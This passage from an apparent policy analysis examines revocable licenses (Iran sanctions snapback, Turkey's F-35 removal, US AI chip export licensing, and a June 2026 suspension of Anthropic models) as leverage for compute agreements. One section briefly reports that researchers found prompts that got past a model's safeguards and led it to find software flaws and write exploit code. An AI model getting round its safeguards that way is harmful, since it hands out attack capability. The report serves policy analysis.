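Russia and China do not accept that snapback was valid. Russia says Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Britain says the sanctions are back in force and bind every UN member.

The clause automatically restored the sanctions, but not a working system to enforce them. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions exists again but is paralyzed and has no chair. The Secretary-General proposed members for a panel of experts, but the Council never approved them. On September 17, 2026, eleven Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate for a year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. They could do so because the reversed vote covered only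 the sanctions themselves, and the panel needed an ordinary resolution. France has suggested a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

Nuclear inspections are in a worse state. Iran has not let the IAEA visit any of the bombed sites since June 2025, and the only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Nobody outside Iran can confirm where the highly enriched uranium is. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*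 (Reuters, 2026).

Iran shut the inspectors out of those sites before the Europeans used snapback, so snapback did not cause the loss of access, but it has not restored access either. The war that began in February 2026 makes the effect of the sanctions almost impossible to isolate. The mid-2026 summary in the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) found no US–Iran talks on ending the conflict.

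An export license for chips could fail as the restored sanctions have, because it relies on other governments to stop their own firms from selling. Revoking an operating license would take effect even if Russia and China thought the licensor had not followed the correct procedure.

### Turkey and the F-35

In 2019, the United States cut Turkey, an ally, off from the F-35, an American-led stealth fighter, even though Turkey had already paid. Turkey had joined the development program in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100 of the aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 of the F-35's components and did an estimated 6 to 7 percent of the program's industrial work, according to Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*. But Turkey also bought the S-400, a Russian air defense system. American officials feared that the system's radars would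 help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and warned Turkey that it would have to choose between the two.

Turkey accepted the first S-400 parts in July 2019, and the United States removed it from the F-35 program within days. Turkey had formally taken ownership of its first jet at a ceremony in Texas a year earlier, but the aircraft stayed in the United States for pilot training and never reached Turkey. Turkey has said it had paid about $1.4 billion. Keeping the jets on U.S. soil during the dispute made revocation very easy.

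Revocation cost the licensor money. The Pentagon estimated that replacing the Turkish suppliers would cost at least $500 million, and it kept using some of their parts until about 2022. Turkey lost its planned fleet and billions of dollars in expected work. Its leaders may have doubted the threat because President Trump publicly sympathized with them, or they may have valued the missiles and better relations with Moscow enough to accept the loss.

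Congress then passed a law that bars the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possesses the S-400, and the United States imposed separate sanctions in 2020. The ban has lasted even though President Trump wants to end it. In July 2026, Trump said that he would lift the sanctions and might sell Turkey the jets (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). Israel objected to Turkey's return. On December 1, Trump said that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the missiles and would get the aircraft.

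The State Department said the official position had not changed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States would have to verify a transfer of the missiles before it went ahead with a sale. Turkey's defense minister wants to settle the matter before 2027, but nobody has announced who will take the missiles. Greece's defense minister said his Saudi counterpart had dismissed reports that Saudi Arabia would take them.

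The theory of renegotiation predicts that two parties who would both gain from restoring access will soon do so. The United States and Turkey have not done so in more than seven years, largely because a president alone cannot waive the law. The law also sets a condition that Turkey can meet and the United States can check, so Turkey has always known what would restore its access. Yet despite the punishment, Turkey has not removed any missile systems. It has agreed to buy 20 Eurofighters and is developing its own fighter, the Kaan, though neither fully replaces the F-35.

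In the final exchange, Turkey has to give up the missiles first and probably can't get them back. The administration must then certify to Congress that Turkey has given them up, and Congress could still obstruct the sale during the waiting period. Fazla (2026), in *Will pragmatism overcome sanctions in Turkish-American diplomacy?*, sees American domestic politics as a threat to Turkey's return.

### Designing the installments

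| Deal | Steps that were quick to undo | Steps that were slow or impossible to undo | What the recipient got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework | Plutonium freeze, oil deliveries | Reactor construction | Oil, but no reactor |
| Bushehr | Fuel deliveries | Building the reactor | Electricity since 2011 |
| Iran deal | Sanctions relief, most enrichment limits | Shipping out enriched uranium | Broad relief for about two years |
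| F-35 | Aircraft deliveries | Turkey's payments | Parts contracts until about 2022, but no jets at home |

Reversible steps work best when both sides can undo them at a similar speed. A developer can resume a paused training run in a day, so an operating license matches that step much better than an export license does. But a deal made only of reversible steps can collapse as quickly as the plutonium freeze did, so a lasting agreement also needs some steps that nobody can undo.

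The order of steps in North Korea's deal let it keep all its spent fuel rods until a final stage that never came. If it had sent out a tenth of the rods with each year's oil, most would have been gone by 2002. North Korea might have refused, since the rods were its insurance against a broken promise, but each batch would have given up only a little of that insurance. In a compute deal, a licensee could hand over its old, uncontrolled chips in similar batches as licensed ones arrived.

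**Verification** has to continue after a violation is punished. North Korea expelled its inspectors after the oil shipments stopped, when it had little left to lose. Suppose licensed compute is worth 60 more to a licensee than its best alternative. If the licensor withdraws all 60 after a violation, the licensee loses nothing more by expelling inspectors. If the licensor withdraws 45 and makes the other 15 conditional on continued inspection, the licensee has a reason to let inspectors stay as long as secrecy is worth less than 15 to it. Withdrawing only 45 weakens the initial threat, so q × r has to be a third higher to deter the same violation.

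Delivering the promised benefits matters as much as threatening to withdraw them. The reactors came too slowly to give North Korea much to lose, and American sanctions removed most of what the Europeans could later threaten to take from Iran. A compute treaty could link the two sides' schedules, so that if chips arrived six months late, the licensee's next step would automatically be postponed by six months. The licensee would then not need to break the deal to protest the delay. Guarding against a licensor that leaves and imposes its own penalties would be harder, unless the remaining licensors could supply enough compute to make staying worthwhile for the licensee.

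Chips have one advantage over reactors and aircraft at the end of a staged deal. A licensee that wants to stay near the frontier will always need another delivery, so the licensor would still have something to offer. That advantage would disappear if the power to revoke expired on a fixed date, as snapback did.

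## Observed practice: AI chip and model licenses, 2022 to 2026

The United States has granted, refused and withdrawn licenses for AI chips since October 2022, and for 18 days in June 2026 it also required licenses for two AI models. This is the closest thing to a real test of revocable compute licenses, but it is imperfect because American officials mostly wanted to hold back China's military and commercial AI, attract investment or gain something in trade talks. No licensee had signed an international safety agreement that it could break.

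### China: controls that good conduct could not lift

In October 2022, US export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so Nvidia designed slower ones that stayed within the limits. The US government tightened the limits in October 2023, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the controls as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy frontier AI. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licenses.) A Chinese developer that gave up all dangerous research would still have been unable to buy an H100. In the deterrence condition, w, the chance that a compliant licensee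 loses access anyway, was therefore 1. The expected loss from any particular misconduct was zero, so the controls could slow Chinese AI but couldn't deter it from misconduct.

In April 2025 the White House announced that H20 shipments to China would need licenses, and it apparently intended to grant none. In July it changed its mind, although no Chinese company had made a promise about AI in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

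The H20 ban lasted about three months. In the earlier renegotiation example, the licensee lost 45 if it lost its license permanently, but it would lose only 4.5 if it lost the license for one quarter. A Chinese company that expected future bans to be as short as the H20 ban would expect to lose a tenth as much from them as from a permanent ban.

### Approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

The next chip, the H200, is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026, BIS began judging H200 licenses for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The buyer had to have export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). These conditions mainly concern who gets the chips, so a buyer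 could meet them and still train a model of any size.

Introl's *The H200 Paradox* reports that the government also charges a 25 percent tariff on the chips. The tariff adds to C, the licensor's cost of revoking, because the government loses the revenue if sales stop. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, the tariff on a million H200s would raise $7.5 billion.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, even though Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. Later in January, Beijing approved imports of over 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to aggregoctt's *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*, which cites Reuters. But in May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that none had shipped. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was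 traveling to Beijing with President Trump to ask for the deliveries and for looser Chinese controls on magnets and gallium.

In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Beijing had discouraged purchases of the H20 too. Chips that Beijing keeps out add nothing to V, so threatening to withdraw them gives Washington no leverage.

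### Where the figure of 879,868 comes from

In November 2026, news reports said that the United States had cleared 879,868 AI chips for China, a figure that came from Congress. The Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to hand over licensing information if the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks for it. On November 19, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the act to publish some of this information.

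The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), gives only rounded figures of "more than 879,000" chips approved and 3.4 million requested. The exact total is in a BIS summary of May 11, 2026, which the committee released with other records. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), the summary covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 onward. Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips, and BIS approved about 26 percent of them across 21 applications.

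Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The remaining 608,000 or so were for other buyers. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

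The total counts approvals, not deliveries, and the released decision records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped". It also stops in May. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms were among the latest to win approval.

If all 879,868 chips had arrived, China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents would have grown by more than 40 percent, because an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. The approved but undelivered chips could have given Washington strong leverage, since it could have released them in batches in return for safety measures. Nothing in the published conditions suggests that it tried this.

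Introl reports that a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress veto individual licenses. This power would raise r, the chance of revocation after a violation, but it would also let Congress stop sales to a buyer that had done nothing wrong.

### The Gulf: leverage used, then given up

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia make no AI chips, so they depend on American suppliers far more than China does. American companies have needed a license to sell them advanced chips since October 2023. That December, the head of G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company with reported ties to Huawei, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. This is good evidence that dependence on licensed chips can change a buyer's conduct, although Washington was worried about China's influence, not the safety of G42's models.

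President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, and American technology companies announced many deals there. Just before the trip, the Commerce Department said it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January. But sales to the Gulf still needed licenses under the older rules, and approvals came slowly.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the department authorized 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. The department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to honor its investment pledges, and it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

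This was much like the first installment of a staged deal. Most of the chips had not yet been delivered, so the United States could have blocked the rest if G42 had broken the security conditions.

On July 14, 2026, it gave up that option for the UAE. A new rule moved the country into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies, whose companies can buy AI chips without a license. By then only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, so the security conditions had hardly been in use. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment.

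Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington more oversight. But revocation would then hurt American shareholders as well as the licensee, as in the data-center example. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

The reasons for the change are partly guesswork. Just Security suggests that the administration wanted to revive stalled investments and reward a vocal supporter in the war with Iran. It also says the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner, through a cryptocurrency firm, may have contributed to the decision.

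The war had also made the leverage less valuable. Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers there had been offline since early March. Just Security estimated that even a six-month construction delay and modest increases in building and insurance costs would make a data center in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. V had fallen because a buyer that can't build data centers has less use for chips.

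The United States could still put the UAE back in its old category, but r is lower because the default has changed. Before July, an Emirati company could not get chips until an American official approved them. Now it gets them unless American officials write a new rule.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

When the July rule removed the earlier licenses for the UAE, it also removed their limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers. The Commerce Department had opened another gap as well. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the department acknowledged in May that its abrupt suspension of the AI Diffusion Rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a license for over a year. Even a perfect inspection system would not have prevented these purchases, because they were not violations.

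A department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addressed both gaps. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The requirement applies worldwide, including to data centers in the UAE.

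"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that work together over a network count as one. A Chinese customer just below the threshold could still perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty limit Scher and colleagues proposed, in about 15 days at full speed. The rule is a serious obstacle to a frontier developer, but it would not enforce a training limit that strict.

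The rule also restores the license requirements that had lapsed and adds new ones for five countries where officials see a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies with headquarters in the United States can still receive chips there without a license if the exporter reports the shipment, so an American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption reduces political opposition to the rule because it spares the firms with the most influence in Washington. Those firms must still meet the worldwide requirement on serving Chinese customers.

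A data center that was already renting significant compute to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". The penalty affects future deliveries because the US government cannot switch off chips that are already installed.

That threat will affect some operators much more than others. Suppose an operator's Chinese business is worth 10, and the American chips it hopes to buy are worth 40 more to it than the alternatives. It will apply for a license or drop its Chinese customers if q × r is at least 0.25. An operator with a full site and no plans to expand loses nothing if the United States refuses to sell it more chips. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the department's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", so operators may challenge them instead of complying.

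John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule by saying that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Three days later, Mast's committee published the H200 approvals. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because Nvidia has faster chips than the H200, but a Chinese buyer would struggle to infer from them what conduct, if any, would secure its supply.

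### The June 2026 model directive

The fastest American withdrawal of access involved AI models, not chips. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company disabled both models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce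 Department had sent the letter.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

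Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that the letter cites. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department applied that regulation here to every foreign person.

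The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The November rule avoids this legal question by controlling the chips that go into data centers rather than customers' access to them.

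The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, the government's action was close to a wrongful cut-off. The government did not publish its evidence.

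On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30, Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a license for either model, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of safeguard failures, and computing power for testing and research.

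### Did the directive enforce a safety commitment?

Of these episodes, the directive comes closest to revocation over safety. The government withdrew access over a reported safety problem and restored it after the licensee fixed the problem. The loss was large enough to matter because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government able to turn off Anthropic's models at will. The government had first asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Politico reported that the company refused. The later order succeeded, as one would expect if the company had underestimated r.

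But Anthropic had broken no written rule, because no standard defined how serious a safeguard failure had to be before the government would act. The government could therefore ask for more than a repair. Some of what Anthropic offered went well beyond one, such as computing power for government research. Its relations with Washington were already poor, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. A licensee that believes it is being singled out has less reason to expect good conduct to protect it.

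On June 26, another developer, OpenAI, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without being ordered to (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI may have agreed because it had just seen a competitor lose access to its customers. But a presidential order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary process for such releases, so the company might have cooperated anyway.

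The government could act within days because a single department made the decision and the licensee was an American company, which could sue but, unlike China, could not embargo gallium. The speed is therefore poor evidence of how quickly the United States would act against China.

The order would have cut off only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell them from American users, so American companies that used the models to defend their own networks lost access too. That made the withdrawal more painful for the licensor and was probably one reason it was short. A more selective cutoff would have hurt the licensor less and been easier to keep in place.

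### Allies look for alternatives

The foreign customers who lost access had done nothing wrong. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) observes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of depending too heavily on a few powerful AI tools, according to Lenta.ru's *Один запрет США вызвал тревогу в Европе и Канаде* (2026), a Russian report relaying Bloomberg.

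Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in France the following week. *World Leaders Want American AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi both raised the possibility that Washington could cut off AI their countries rely on. Governments at the meeting discussed how to depend less on American technology companies, according to Europe Sun's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders*. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026) described America's allies as speeding up plans for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission.

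Even a short cut-off can have this effect. In the earlier stockpile example, a reserve was worth buying only if the chance of losing the license was above one in six. An ally that put the chance at 5 percent before June would not have bought one. If 18 days without the models raised its estimate to 20 percent, a reserve would be worth buying, and once the ally had one, it would have less to lose by breaking a safety commitment.

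The extent of the change is easy to exaggerate. *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (Sandle, 2026) cites Canada's domestic computing program as a response to dependence, but the program began in 2024. Many sovereign data centers will also run on American chips. They would protect a government from losing access to an American model or cloud provider, but not from losing its next shipment of chips.

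Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most states could train their own frontier models. The cost of keeping up grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of cheaper protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, models that run on domestic computers, and shared regional facilities.

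Open-weight models are the quickest substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test, published in July 2026, of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20 such break-ins.

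By the first measure, A was about 60 percent of V for a government that wanted to use AI to test its own defenses. That fallback is useful, but it means relying on a model from America's main rival. Newer open-weight models will have raised A since then, but closed models have also improved.

### Withdrawals, conduct and results

| Episode | Did the United States withdraw access? | Was the withdrawal or condition tied to conduct? | Did the other side change course? |
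|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales to China, 2025 | Yes, for about three months | No | Made no promise about AI, and later discouraged purchases |
| H200 sales to China, 2026 | No | Partly, through customer screening | Beijing held back imports |
| Gulf licenses, 2023–2026 | No, but it delayed approvals | Partly, through security and investment conditions | G42 began dropping Chinese hardware, and the UAE came under pressure to honor its investment pledges |
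| Data centers serving China, November 2026 | It added a license requirement | Yes, to renting out significant compute | The first deadline is in February 2027 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, within hours, for 18 days | Partly, to a disputed safeguard failure | Anthropic added safeguards, and allies looked for substitutes |

G42 and Anthropic, the two licensees that most clearly changed their conduct, had few alternatives and no good way to retaliate. China had domestic chips, a stockpile and control over minerals that American industry needs, and it gave up nothing on AI. Miller found the same pattern in nuclear sanctions, where dependence on the United States mattered most. Two cooperative licensees are too few to confirm the pattern for compute, and each had other reasons to cooperate. G42 wanted American investment, and Anthropic is based in San Francisco.

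No licensee in these episodes made a clear safety promise, broke it and then lost its license, so they provide little evidence of how Washington would respond to a broken treaty. They do give licensees reason to doubt that American policy will stay the same for long. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington blocked H20 sales, allowed them, opened the way for sales of a much better chip, exempted the UAE from licensing and then tightened the rules for data centers around the world. A government negotiating a ten-year compute agreement would have to ask whether either the threat of revocation or the promise of continued access would last that long.
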